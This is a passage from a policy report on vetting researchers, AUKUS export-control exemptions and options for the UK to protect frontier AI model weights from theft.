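| 9. Citizen of the hostile state, resident 3 years | None | None | None |
| 10. Brazilian citizen, resident 1 year | None | None | SECRET |
| **Total at SECRET or above** | **5** | **5** | **9** |
| **Total at TOP SECRET** | **4** | **5** | **5** |

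The UK and Australia can each clear five researchers to SECRET, but the two groups differ. Only researchers 1, 2 and 4 could work at that level in all three countries.

The totals depend heavily on how officials treat time abroad. If British officials accepted foreign records as readily as I have assumed Canadian officials do, they could clear eight people to SECRET. If Canadian officials could verify only time spent in Canada, their total would fall from nine to five. Nationality rules could also matter: if the British government reserved the London posts for its own nationals, only three people there could work at TOP SECRET.

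In Ottawa, researchers 3, 8 and 10 could each wait about 11 months for a Secret clearance because of their time abroad.

I chose this mix of people to test the rules, and a real lab's totals would depend on its own staff. Thiergart observes that many key technical staff at American labs are not US citizens, which suggests that a citizenship rule could exclude a large share of key technical staff.

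### Whether labs should vet all their staff

The main argument for vetting everyone is that an insider does not have to break in. RAND expects labs at SL3 and above to be able to stop insiders. An ordinary background check may not reveal that an engineer has large debts or that a foreign government is threatening their relatives. Jobs at a lab also change quickly. Someone who works on small models today may need access to the most capable one next month, and a lab that had already vetted them could move them without delay.

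But a lab that vets everyone could lose people it cannot easily replace. Half of the Canberra team could not get a clearance, and a researcher in Ottawa might take a job elsewhere instead of waiting 11 months for one.

Nationality is also a crude measure of risk. Australia's rules would exclude a French citizen with 11 years of local records but accept an Australian who had spent eight of the last ten years abroad. Foreign ties can matter, since a foreign government may find it easier to pressure its own citizens or people with family in that country. But officials can examine those ties directly, as British vetting officers do, without excluding everyone who holds a foreign passport. Residence rules are easier to justify because officials need records to check, though these rules also affect recent immigrants most.

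Vetting can also create legal trouble for the employer. HCR Law's *Security clearance and your workforce* (2026) warns that vetting outcomes can disproportionately affect some groups. If the government refuses to clear someone, the company must decide whether to dismiss or move them, which could lead to a discrimination claim. The company may then have to defend that decision without knowing why officials refused.

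Employees may not know why they were refused clearance. In the UK, existing employees and contractors can appeal, first internally and then to an independent panel, but job applicants without an offer cannot. Canadian officials must normally give clearance applicants a summary of the concerns and a chance to respond before deciding, although the summary can leave out secret information.

### Vetting only the people who can copy the weights

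A lab could avoid much of this by vetting only the people who can copy its weights. Suppose three members of each ten-person team manage the servers that hold the weights. The lab could give those jobs to researchers 1, 2 and 4, who qualify for TOP SECRET in all three countries. The other seven could run experiments through a system that returns results but never the weights. A researcher who failed vetting could stay at the lab in another role, which would also reduce the risk of a discrimination claim.

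Governments already vary vetting according to what a person can do on a computer system. Canada's directive lists administrator access among the permissions that come with a Secret clearance, but not those that come with reliability status. The UK has an enhanced Security Check, with a compulsory interview, for some posts that give access to specified information systems.

This approach works only if the technical barriers are effective. Some safety and interpretability researchers need to examine the weights directly, so the lab would have to vet them too or give them a closely monitored place to work. An unvetted engineer might also sabotage the training code or memorise a valuable research idea.

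The larger obstacle is that a lab cannot get its staff vetted without a sponsor, and it usually needs to do government work to get one. But the UK already vets some people whose jobs involve no government secrets. Airport staff need an Accreditation Check to enter restricted areas unescorted, and people with frequent, uncontrolled access to the most sensitive category of nuclear material need Developed Vetting. Ministers could extend vetting to staff who handle the weights of the most capable models, if they were willing to have a department sponsor those staff.

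## AUKUS and the sharing of advanced technology

AUKUS is a defence partnership that Australia, the UK and the United States announced in September 2021. Export laws can require a licence to share technology even between people whom both governments trust. For example, an engineer in London with the highest British clearance may still need a licence to email a radar design to a colleague in Sydney, because the email counts as an export. As part of AUKUS, the three countries have since 2024 dropped most of these licence requirements for defence trade among themselves.

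AUKUS has two parts. Pillar I is a plan to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. Pillar II is joint work on other advanced military capabilities, including AI, quantum technology, undersea drones, hypersonic missiles and electronic warfare. Separate laws govern the American role in the submarine plan, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The licence reform therefore matters most for Pillar II.

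### What Pillar II has done with AI

The three AUKUS countries held their first joint AI trial in April 2023 at Upavon in southern England. Dstl, the British defence laboratory, organised it, and more than 70 military staff, civilian officials and contractors took part. Drones and ground vehicles from the three countries worked together to find and follow military targets. Engineers retrained AI models while the drones were in the air and exchanged models between countries, and the governments called both world firsts. Their announcement gave no accuracy figures, so it is better evidence that the countries could share working models than that the models performed well.

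Later in 2023, a trial in Australia tested how robotic vehicles performed under jamming and other electronic attacks. That December, the three defence ministers said their countries would use common AI software on P-8A patrol aircraft to process data from buoys that listen for submarines.

An engineer can send a target-recognition model to another country in minutes, but an export licence can take weeks. If the three countries want to exchange models routinely, not only in trials that officials have arranged, their companies need a faster way to get permission.

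AUKUS was in some doubt in 2025, when the Pentagon reviewed whether it suited the Trump administration's priorities. The Pentagon finished the review in December but did not publish it. It said the partnership would go ahead, with changes to strengthen it. That month, American and Australian ministers called for companies to make more use of the new licence exemptions.

### The American exemption

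Under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), a company normally needs a State Department licence to export anything on the US Munitions List, including software and technical data. The controls still apply after the item leaves the United States, so a British company needs US permission to transfer an American radar to an Australian company.

Section 126.7 of the regulations, in force since 1 September 2024, removes the licence requirement for many transfers among the three countries. The text in eCFR's *Exemptions for defense trade and cooperation*, an online edition of US regulations, sets these conditions:

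- The transfer must be to or within the territory of Australia, the UK or the United States.
- The sender, the recipient and any broker must each be an eligible American company or person registered with the State Department, a national government body of one of the three countries, or an authorised user.
- The item must not be on the Excluded Technology List.
- The value must be below the level at which the State Department has to notify Congress, and the deal must not involve manufacturing significant military equipment abroad.
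- The sender must include the standard notice about where the item may go.

An authorised user is a British or Australian organisation that its own government and the United States have both approved. The Ministry of Defence runs the British scheme, but under an exchange of notes published by the UK government (2024), the US State Department must approve both the process and the decisions about who joins, so it can veto any British company. American companies need only their ordinary registration.

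More than 700 British and Australian organisations had become authorised users by late December 2025, according to the U.S. Department of State's final rule, *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025).

The exemption can cover classified items, but it does not replace facility clearances or vetting. A separate exemption lets British and Australian nationals who also hold another nationality receive classified items if they have a clearance equivalent to SECRET or above and meet the other conditions. The researcher in the London team with British and French nationality could therefore qualify.

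The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Arms Transfer Restrictions and AUKUS Cooperation* describes an older route: defence trade treaties with the UK and Australia, which took effect in 2012 and 2013 and exempt certain transfers among approved organisations. The Australian Department of Defence now advises companies to consider section 126.7 before the Australian treaty. The treaty requires membership of the Defence Industry Security Program and involves more applications, reports and compliance checks than section 126.7.

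### What the excluded list keeps out

The United States still requires a licence or another exemption for its most sensitive military technology. The list, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 126*, excludes:

- most technology covered by the Missile Technology Control Regime, an international agreement on missile exports;
- nuclear weapons technology, and chemical and biological agents;
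- design and manufacturing know-how for crewed submarines;
- features that stop people from taking equipment apart to study it, unless they are already installed in the equipment they protect;
- classified versions of some sensors, electronic warfare equipment and intelligence systems.

The list does not mention AI by name, but its last entry could affect new AI systems. That entry covers Category XXI of the Munitions List, which is for items that the State Department has decided to control although they fit no other category. The exemption does not apply to these items unless the department specifically includes them. A new kind of military AI that fits no existing category could therefore need a licence at first.

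The December 2025 rule kept the main exemption and added one for companies supporting the three countries' armed forces abroad. For example, a British contractor working alongside Australian troops in another country can now receive American spare parts there without a new licence, if the parts originally left the United States with approval. The contractor must be an authorised user, and the excluded list still applies. The State Department has promised to review that list every year for the first five years.

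### Australia's three new offences

Before the exemption could take effect, the State Department had to certify that Australia and the UK had export controls comparable to those of the US. Australia's Defence Trade Controls Amendment Act 2024 therefore waived most permits for trade with the UK and the US and introduced controls on sharing technology with everyone else.

The new controls apply to technology on Australia's export control list, which has a military part and a "dual-use" part for items with both civilian and military uses. Defence Export Controls' *Export Control Changes* (2024), a set of training slides from the Australian regulator, describes three new offences:

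| Section | What may now need a permit | Items covered | Some exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10A | Giving controlled technology to a foreign person in Australia | All military and dual-use technology on the list | People from 31 approved countries; people with at least a Negative Vetting 1 clearance or an equivalent from a close ally |
| 10B | Passing on, outside Australia, an item that needed a permit to leave Australia | Military items except firearms; the more sensitive dual-use items | Transfers from the UK or the US; transfers after 6 or 12 months, depending on the item |
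| 10C | An Australian abroad giving technical help to a foreign person abroad | Military items only | Help received in Canada, New Zealand, the UK or the US by people from those countries; some maintenance |

The criminal penalties took effect on 1 March 2025. Offenders face up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to A$825,000 at the late-2024 penalty unit rate, or both.

Section 10A would matter most to a frontier lab, because it controls conversations and shared folders inside one office. Suppose the Canberra team of ten researchers worked on a military AI system whose technology was on the control list. The French, Indian and American researchers could see the technology without a permit, because their countries are on the approved list. The Brazilian would need an individual permit unless they had become a permanent resident, because the law treats permanent residents as Australian. The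 researcher who is a citizen of both Australia and a hostile state would not need a permit.

This is much more open than Australia's citizenship rule for vetting, though it still relies mainly on nationality. The exceptions for approved countries and cleared people do not apply to anything on Australia's own list of excluded technology.

Australia also exempts technology that comes from "fundamental research", meaning basic or applied research that is intended for publication and free of security restrictions. A university team that publishes its work on cyber security would qualify, but a lab that kept its research secret for commercial reasons would not. The lab would still need a permit only if the technology was on the control list.

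Australian companies enrol for the licence-free system online. "Partial" access covers only Australian law, and "full" access adds the American exemption, for which the United States must also approve the company. Users no longer need a permit for each qualifying transfer, but before sending anything out of Australia they must tell the regulator what they are sending and to whom. They must also keep records for five years.

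### The British licence and its amendments

The UK used an open general licence, a standing permission that companies can register to use. It covers military items and most dual-use items on the British control lists. According to the Department for Business and Trade's *Open general licence (AUKUS nations) guidance note*, a company must first become an authorised user and then register through the government's export licensing website. When the licence launched, the Export Control Joint Unit (2024), which runs British export licensing, said that recipients must be authorised users too.

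The government has replaced the licence three times:

- In March 2025 it brought the licence closer to the American excluded list, according to the Export Control Joint Unit's *Notice to exporters 2025/07* (2025).
- In October 2025 it excluded more nerve agents and some equipment for naval nuclear propulsion, and clarified the rules on classified material, according to the Export Control Joint Unit's *NTE 2025/26* (2025).
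- In April 2026 it allowed exports to the three countries' armed forces, including when deployed, according to the Export Control Joint Unit's *NTE 2026/10* (2026).

A company with an export licence may still have to wait for security officials to approve classified exports. The October 2025 version of the UK government's *Open General Licence (AUKUS Nations)* (2025) required companies to get written permission to export anything marked OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE or above. They used the F1686 procedure if the export supported a British defence contract and F680 if it did not. For SECRET material, they also needed a transport plan approved through ISAC, the office that clears British sites.

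### One program in three countries

Suppose an American company has designed an AI program for military intelligence and trained it to identify ships from their radar signals. The company wants a British partner to test the program and then pass it to an Australian company for further tests.

The Munitions List covers software "specially designed for intelligence purposes" that analyses signals such as radar. The U.S. Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2026) extended that wording for two more years in August 2026, because an earlier version might have led exporters to think such software was no longer controlled.

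1. The American company checks the excluded list. A classified version of the program would need a licence, but this version is unclassified and has no other excluded feature.
2. It looks up the British company on the State Department's list of authorised users. It should do this again before each transfer, because users are responsible for noticing when a company has been removed.
3. It confirms that the value is low enough and that its partner will not manufacture military equipment under the deal. It then adds the required notice and sends the program without a licence.
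4. The British company tests the program and prepares to send it to Australia. American law still applies, but section 126.7 also covers this second transfer because the Australian company is an authorised user.
5. The British company must also comply with British law. It uses the open general licence, after checking that the program is not among the British exclusions, and keeps a record showing that the recipient was an authorised user at the time.
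6. The Australian company receives the program. It needs full access to the licence-free system, because partial access does not cover American-controlled items. It must also check which of its foreign employees may see the program under both American and Australian law.

The companies have avoided needing an individual licence for each transfer, but have had to consult three countries' rules. If the Australian company later wanted to share the program with a Japanese partner, it would need American authorisation and perhaps an Australian permit. The British company could not rely on the main exemption to send the program to its own office in Germany.

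The U.S. Department of State confirmed that American re-export controls also cover military products made abroad with technical data sent under the exemption. The rule does not mention AI models, but officials could plausibly apply these controls to a military model that a British company trained on American technical data. A company that hoped to sell its model worldwide might therefore prefer to train it without that data.

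### Why a commercial model gains nothing

A general-purpose model is not designed for military use, so it would normally be outside the Munitions List and probably outside Canada's list of controlled goods too. The U.S. Department of State's *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* explains that, with few exceptions, American items not covered by ITAR fall under the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations. Section 126.7 waives only ITAR licences, so it would not help a lab that needed Commerce's permission to export its model. Commerce has separately eased some of its own controls for Australia and the UK, according to vLex's *Export Control Exemptions Facilitate US Defense And Sensitive Technology Trade*.

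If the American frontier lab trained a military version of its model, it could send that version's weights to its London and Canberra subsidiaries without a licence, provided both became authorised users and the version met the other conditions. The original weights would remain under the commercial rules.

The US government could also add the most capable commercial models to the Munitions List, which might bring them within the exemption. The lab would be worse off, because it could transfer the weights more easily to the UK and Australia but would need a licence or another exemption to send them almost anywhere else.

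Authorised-user status also would not show that a company could protect weights from theft. When a commenter asked whether the approval process included audits, certifications or supply chain reviews, the State Department replied only that it was a process for governments to vet users. Another commenter wanted the three countries to adopt common cyber security standards for sharing defence technology, but the department said this was outside the scope of the rule.

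### How much companies use the exemptions

A large volume of trade could qualify for the licence-free system. Before the reform, Australian companies needed about 900 permits a year for exports to the UK and the United States, worth A$5 billion. Defence Export Controls estimated that the reform would cover 70 per cent of American defence exports to Australia that had been subject to ITAR. These figures don't show how much companies have transferred without a licence.

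The governments do not appear to have published a count of those transfers. The 700 authorised users show that many companies wanted access, but a company can enrol and then rarely use that access.

Some companies still seem to prefer licences. According to the Australian Department of Defence's *Utilising the AUKUS licence-free environment to support projects under AUKUS* (2026), senior American and Australian officials exchanged letters on 18 February 2026 encouraging companies to use exemptions "rather than defaulting to licence applications". The letters did not change any law. Officials would have had little reason to write them if companies were already using the exemptions whenever they could.

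A cautious company has good reason to apply for a licence anyway, because a licence is the government's confirmation that the transfer is legal. A company that relies on an exemption makes that judgement itself and could face prosecution if it is wrong.

### Whether exclusions and paperwork blunt the reform

Brinley Salzmann, director of overseas and exports at the British trade association ADS, called the American excluded list "still quite extensive and complex". He argued that the reform would succeed only if companies became authorised users, registered for the British licence and used it. Before the exemption took effect, the United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, said that all three governments needed to do more to create even a limited free-trade zone for defence.

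Companies made similar complaints to the State Department. Some found enrolment slow, burdensome and inconsistent between countries. Others wanted the three governments to align their lists of excluded technologies, since a company may have to check the same item against more than one list. One commenter warned that keeping submarine technology on the American list would disrupt both pillars of AUKUS.

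The State Department replied that the lists cannot match perfectly because each country starts from a different control list. It said that it had simplified the terms for authorised users and that it still needed to review exports of critical submarine technology. It also reported that, over three months, the excluded list would have barred about 18 per cent of licence requests for Australia and the UK, and that it processed those requests in an average of 16.6 days. The law requires it to aim for 30 days for requests related to government-to-government agreements and 45 days for others.

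The figures support the department's claim that the list affects only a minority of trade. A wait of two or three weeks is tolerable for a shipment of parts, but more of a problem for AI engineers who retrain a model every few days, unless one licence covers all the versions. The 18 per cent figure also gives every request equal weight. Pillar II concentrates on advanced technology, so the list may affect a larger share of its projects.

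The other 82 per cent are harder to explain. The department did not date the three months, but if the exemption was already in force, companies were applying for many licences for items that were not on the excluded list. Some of those transfers probably failed another condition, for example because the recipient was not yet an authorised user. In other cases the companies may have preferred a licence. If so, enrolling more users and clarifying the guidance might help as much as shortening the list.

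### Canada's position

Canada is not part of the licence-free system. In September 2024 the AUKUS governments said they were consulting Canada, New Zealand and South Korea about working together on Pillar II projects, but joining a project would not by itself give Canadian companies the American exemption. When a commenter proposed adding Canada, the State Department refused because the law behind section 126.7 covers only Australia and the UK. Congress would probably have to change that law before Canada could be added.

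An older ITAR exemption covers some of Canada's defence trade with the United States, and Canadian licence applications qualify for the same faster processing as British and Australian ones. Canada is also on Australia's list of approved countries, so a Canadian engineer in Canberra could see most controlled technology without a permit.

The American lab could therefore share an unclassified military model between London and Canberra under section 126.7, but it would need a different legal basis to send the same weights to Ottawa. If the Canadian exemption did not cover them, the lab would have to apply for a licence.

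## A frontier AI lab in London under UK security rules

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all have research teams in London. DeepMind is based there but owned by Google, and the other two are American companies, so officials would treat a British subsidiary of any of them as foreign-controlled if it applied for a facility security clearance.

DeepMind has about 2,000 employees in the UK, far more than OpenAI or Anthropic, according to City AM's *OpenAI backs London with hub expansion and new roles*. In spring 2026 OpenAI had around 200 people in London and was preparing a permanent office for 544, due to open in 2027, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI to open first permanent London office in 2027*. Anthropic had slightly more than 200 and was planning an office for up to 800, according to CDO Magazine's *Anthropic Expands London Presence with New Office for 800 Employees* (2026).

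These offices do technical work as well as sales. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that London staff had already played a key role in building GPT-5.2 and the coding tool Codex, according to ITPro's *‘A huge vote of confidence’*. ITPro's *OpenAI announces first permanent London office in UK expansion push* reports that London teams also work on future models. Some of these teams probably need access to OpenAI's unreleased models.

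The weights may still be outside Britain, since an engineer in King's Cross can work on a model stored in California. OpenAI planned a large computing project in Britain, Stargate UK, but paused it in April 2026 because of high energy costs and regulatory hurdles, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI opens London office with room for over 500 employees*.

### What the labs share with the AI Security Institute

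The British government's closest technical contact with the labs is through the AI Security Institute (AISI), which it founded in 2023 to test advanced models for dangerous abilities such as hacking or helping to make weapons. AISI has about 100 employees, some from the intelligence agencies, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. It assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study for the defence research institute RUSI.

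The labs cooperate voluntarily with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* reports that in October 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI described how they had worked with AISI and its American counterpart to find weaknesses in their safeguards. AISI said both companies had given it in-depth access, including tools and details of safeguards that were not public. In April 2026 AISI was the only government body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to test its Mythos model.

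But the labs do not tell AISI how they train their leading models, and AISI cannot stop a release. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a member of the House of Lords complained in June 2026 that Anthropic had launched two models even though AISI had already found ways around their safeguards.

AISI's tests mainly show what a model will do for someone using it. A model could do well on all of them even if its weights were stored on a poorly protected server.

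### Why the weights are not classified

Because British classification follows government work, who made a file, and for whom, can matter more than what the file could do:

- If AISI writes a report on how to make a model give instructions for a weapon, the government can classify the report.
- If a lab gives AISI a copy of its weights, government rules protect that copy but not the one on the lab's servers.
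- If a lab trains a version of its model on SECRET recordings under a defence contract, the contract can require it to protect the new weights as SECRET.
- If a lab trains a far more capable model for its commercial customers, no classification applies.

The government could not solve this simply by becoming a customer, because a department that pays to use a model over the internet does not own the model's weights, just as it does not own the source code of its email software.

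### Advice and laws that already apply

A lab without clearance can still get government advice. The National Protective Security Authority, part of MI5, advises companies on spies, dishonest employees and the security of buildings. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, advises them on computer security. In their joint Secure Innovation guidance, the two bodies advise technology companies to identify their most important assets, make a board member responsible for security and look carefully at investors and partners. Neither body can force a lab to follow its advice.

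The National Security Act 2023 makes it a crime to steal a trade secret for a foreign power, with a maximum sentence of 14 years. The Act defines a trade secret as information that experts in the field do not generally know, that would lose value if they did, and that its owner could reasonably be expected to protect. The weights of an unreleased model should easily meet this definition. The thief must know, or have good reason to know, that the copying is unauthorised, and prosecutors must show a link to a foreign power.

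If the theft takes place entirely abroad, the offence applies only if a British national, resident or company had possession or control of the secret, so it matters which company in a group controls the weights. The Act punishes the thief and does not require the lab to have good security. It would do little to deter a hacker whose government would never extradite them.

The broader Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend existing cyber rules to data centres, companies that manage other firms' computer systems, and suppliers that regulators designate as critical (Shelby, *The UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, 2026). They would have to report a serious incident within 24 hours and send a fuller report within 72 hours (Business Quarter, *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges*, 2026). This would include breaches that do not interrupt a service, which matters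 for model weights because copying them does not stop the model from running. The Bill was still before Parliament in late November, and the House of Lords was due to consider it again on 7 December.

The government's October amendment on AI could cover the labs themselves. Smith explains that if an energy company or data centre used a model, its developer could count as a critical supplier and face sanctions if it refused an inspection or test. Because a lab would come under these powers through its customers, it is less clear whether ministers could use them to protect a model that the lab had not yet released to anyone.

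### London staff and American servers

Suppose the American lab keeps all its weights in California, and the ten researchers at its London subsidiary log in remotely. The subsidiary has no government work, so nobody can sponsor it for clearance.

If the lab won a contract to test the model on SECRET data at its London office, clearance would cover the premises, the staff who handled the data and the computers that held it. It would not cover the servers in California, which British officials have no power to inspect. The researchers could not simply send SECRET data to those servers, so the lab would probably have to bring a copy of the model to London.

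For the weights, the main danger in this arrangement is the connection between the two offices. How much a spy could steal through it depends on what each researcher's account can do. Hurel and colleagues distinguish three levels of access for outside testers, which work equally well for a remote office:

- With black-box access, a researcher can ask the model questions and see its answers.
- With grey-box access, the researcher can also see some of its internal calculations.
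- With white-box access, the researcher can examine the weights, the training data and the model's design.

A spy who took over a black-box account could misuse the model and perhaps learn something about how it works, but could not download it. A white-box account might let the spy copy everything. The lab could give most of its London staff one of the two lower levels of access and reserve white-box access for a few people. Hurel and colleagues also warn about stolen passwords and about access that continues after a tester has finished. The lab could reduce the second risk by making each researcher's permission expire when an experiment ends.

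British criminal law would cover only part of the risk. If a foreign intelligence service bribed a researcher in London to copy the weights, the trade secrets offence would apply because the crime took place in Britain. If the same service broke into the Californian servers from abroad, the offence probably would not apply, because an American company controls the weights.

### Weights in a British data centre

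If the London subsidiary rents servers at a data centre in England and stores a full copy of the weights there, the weights do not become classified, and the data centre does not need clearance to hold them. If the subsidiary also had a defence contract, it might keep SECRET recordings in a separate, approved part of the building. Officials would inspect that part and the security around it. The clearance would not cover the commercial weights, even if they were in the next room.

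Ordinary British law, however, would give the lab more protection. If the subsidiary controlled its own copy, the trade secrets offence could apply even to hackers working entirely from abroad. The cyber bill would require the data centre operator to report serious incidents, but an operator that provides only space, power and cooling might never notice a theft from a tenant's servers. The lab would be more likely to notice, but it might have no duty to report the theft unless the law also covered the lab.

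The government is working on the technical side of this problem. According to the UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026), AISI, the NCSC and the technology department have set up a joint research programme to protect weights in large computing centres. Its possible areas of work include:

- links that let questions and answers pass between a secure system and an ordinary one but block other data;
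- hardware that protects the weights even while a chip is using them;
- ways for servers to prove that they are running only approved software and unaltered weights;
- monitoring of the very fast connections between AI chips, where an intruder could move around unnoticed.

Several of these would fill gaps in the British cyber standard for defence suppliers, but the programme is still research. In January 2026 officials were asking companies which methods were ready to use, how much they would slow a model down and who would pay for them. Asking who would pay suggests that officials did not assume labs would buy better protection without being told to.

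A British copy also gives thieves a second target, besides the parent's copy in California.

### A separate site for SECRET work

The lab could also set up a small cleared site and adapt the model there for the Ministry of Defence. The work might go like this:

1. The ministry sponsors the site, and the Industry Security Assurance Centre (ISAC) clears it before the ministry awards the contract.
2. The parent sends over a copy of its commercial model, and staff check that nobody has altered it on the way.
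3. Vetted engineers load the copy onto isolated computers and train it further on SECRET data.
4. The contract's security aspects letter lists the data, the test results and the adapted weights, all of which stay at the site or go to the ministry.
5. When the parent releases a better model, the engineers bring it in and repeat the training.

Clearance would cover far more here than in the other two arrangements. Officials would inspect the site and approve its computers, and the lab would have a legal duty to protect the adapted weights. But the original weights would still be on the lab's commercial servers. A foreign intelligence service that stole them would get nearly all of the model's general abilities and miss only what the SECRET data had added. It would have little reason to attack the better-defended copy unless it wanted the military secrets.

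Improvements made at the cleared site would be hard to share. If an engineer there found a way to make the model run twice as fast, the parent company would want to use it everywhere, but the ministry would first have to decide whether the method revealed anything about the SECRET work. The engineer would still know the method while the ministry decided, so the lab might have to stop its cleared staff from moving freely between military and commercial projects.

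The table shows how much each arrangement would change the way the London subsidiary works. The first two columns assume the subsidiary has no classified contracts.

| | Weights in California | Weights in a British data centre | Cleared site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | No nationality rule | No nationality rule | At least half British directors living in the UK; a British chair if the board is evenly split |
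| Staff | The lab's own checks | The lab's own checks, plus any the data centre makes on its technicians | Government vetting; five of the ten researchers in the earlier example could reach SECRET |
| Remote work | The lab decides | The lab decides, including whether engineers in California can log in | SECRET work from home only rarely, with ISAC's written consent; no routine access from California |
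| Public statements | Free to describe its security | Free to describe its security | May not advertise the clearance |

The lab could reduce the changes to its board by putting the cleared site in a separate company. The lab could still publish the measures that protect its commercial model, but it could not mention that government inspectors had approved one of its sites.

### Ministers' changing position on an AI law

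None of the three arrangements gives the government authority over the security of the lab's main model. Such authority would probably require a new law, and ministers have been inconsistent about whether they want one.

In August 2026 the government did not rule out a legal duty to test models before release (eWeek, *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, 2026). *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that by October the government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go. That month the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and told companies not to release systems whose risks they could not control (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026).

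MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked for much more in November, including a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. Their report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), pointed out that the UK has no legal framework for frontier AI and identified ten gaps, including no mandatory incident reporting and no power to halt a model's deployment.

Ministers instead want to seek common international safeguards first, using Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a frontier AI law. He argued that no country could pass one alone and that Britain might lose access to the best models if it tried, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one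 country could pass’*. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

This argument is mostly about testing models and controlling their release. The committee's ten gaps do not include the theft of weights, although two of them, on containing unreleased models and reporting incidents, are closely related. Reynolds's worry about losing access also applies less directly to a rule on protecting weights stored in Britain, because a lab could comply with it, or keep its weights elsewhere, without changing which models it sells to British customers.

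### Four ways to protect the weights

**Advice only.** The government could continue to offer labs advice and research and leave the decisions to them. This is closest to current policy. It is cheap, can change as quickly as the technology does, and keeps the labs on good terms with AISI. The committee's complaint about voluntary testing applies here too, because a lab can stop cooperating when it becomes inconvenient. *Closing the AI Security Gap* urges companies to strengthen their own security now but predicts that voluntary action will not be enough, since they have powerful commercial reasons to do little.

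The technology department could sponsor a lab for clearance without sending it any secrets. The lab would get vetting for key staff, regular inspections and classified briefings on threats. Ministers would have to change the rule that clearance depends on a contract for classified work. The department and the lab would also need a binding agreement that listed the model weights as protected, because a security aspects letter covers only government work.

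Neither the committee's five approaches nor the measures Narayan announced in October include this kind of sponsorship. Thiergart's call for labs and government to work together on SL5 comes closest to supporting it, though Thiergart doubted that American-style clearances would fit.

**Voluntary membership.** The government could open a security program to any lab that wants to join, as Australia does for defence suppliers. A start-up could then get help before its model became valuable enough to attract spies. This option is also missing from the committee's list and Narayan's measures, so the case for it rests mainly on how the Australian program works.

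A British version would need its own standard for protecting model weights. It would also have to offer labs something, such as vetting, that they cannot already get from a defence cyber certificate. As in Australia, the firms that most need it might not join.

Parliament could require anyone who holds the weights of a sufficiently capable model in Britain to register, as Canada requires for controlled military goods. A registered lab would have to name a responsible official, write a security plan, report thefts quickly and admit inspectors. The closest proposal in the British debate is the committee's duty to prevent harm, which is much broader and does not specifically call for registration.

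After setting out its security levels, RAND published another report in which it looked to other industries for models. It studied seven American systems of security rules in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and identified possible approaches for both government and industry.

The hardest part might be deciding who has to register. If the duty applied only to weights stored in Britain, the American lab could avoid it by moving its British copy of the weights to California and having its London staff log in remotely. Parliament could prevent this by also covering people in Britain who can copy weights held abroad. The lab would then have to register its white-box researchers in London, though not necessarily staff who could only query the model.

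### The costs and risks of government involvement

RAND acknowledges that strict rules could slow innovation, make it harder for small companies to compete and weaken a country's AI industry. Britain would have to be especially careful, since the pause in Stargate UK shows that a large developer can reconsider an investment there.

But the biggest labs can afford better security. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026 and Anthropic at $380 billion in February, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. The essay suggests starting with the most dangerous models that companies use internally, including versions without safety restrictions, so that labs do not have to apply the strictest controls to everything at once. A law could also exempt companies whose models are well below the frontier. A law would help a lab that wants to spend more on security but fears falling behind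 rivals that do not.

Strict security could also drive researchers away. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic compete for many of the same people in London, and a researcher who disliked vetting could join a competitor in the same district. A legal duty on all three would remove that incentive, though the researcher could still leave for San Francisco. The lab could reduce the problem by vetting only staff who can copy the weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends surveying employees before changing their working conditions and offering support such as counselling and flexible hours to the security and safety teams under most pressure. Neither measure would help someone who failed vetting because of where they had lived.

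Closer government involvement might also make the labs more secretive. Clearances are confidential, and AISI already shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies, so the public might be told that a lab was secure without being able to check. Officials could publish the security standard, the names of the labs that met it and the number of serious breaches, while keeping secret the detailed technical findings, which would help an attacker. There is little point in hiding which labs the government inspects, since foreign intelligence services already know that the leading ones are worth attacking.

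A government that controls a lab's clearance could use it to pressure the lab on other matters. Ministers might, for example, threaten to withdraw vetting from a lab that refused to work on a military project. The US government has recently shown that it can order powerful models out of service, according to the University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026). RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* treats another recent American decision, an export control directive, as evidence of the control Washington can have over any AI lab. Parliament could limit the danger in Britain by setting out the grounds for penalties and letting labs appeal, as Australian and Canadian firms can.

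In practice the British government may have too little leverage. Constantin notes that officials fear AISI could lose its early access to American models if Britain creates a regulator. Smith cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK and 11 per cent in the European Union, compared with the United States. The figures support the worry that regulation can reduce a country's access to models, though companies released the great majority of models in the EU without such delays, despite its AI Act. Britain might face less resistance if it adopted security rules that its allies also accepted. CEPA, an American policy institute, warns that companies could otherwise face a patchwork of overlapping national systems for evaluating AI.

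A lab could pass every inspection and still have its weights stolen, because ordinary British clearance was not designed for thousands of AI chips serving customers around the clock. Inspectors could add to the risk if a foreign intelligence service stole their passwords or recruited one of them. They should therefore work on the lab's premises with permissions that expire when they leave, and should not take copies of the weights away. The rules would also have to require tests in which skilled attackers try to steal a model as a foreign intelligence service would, because years of inspections might not show whether the lab could stop such a theft.

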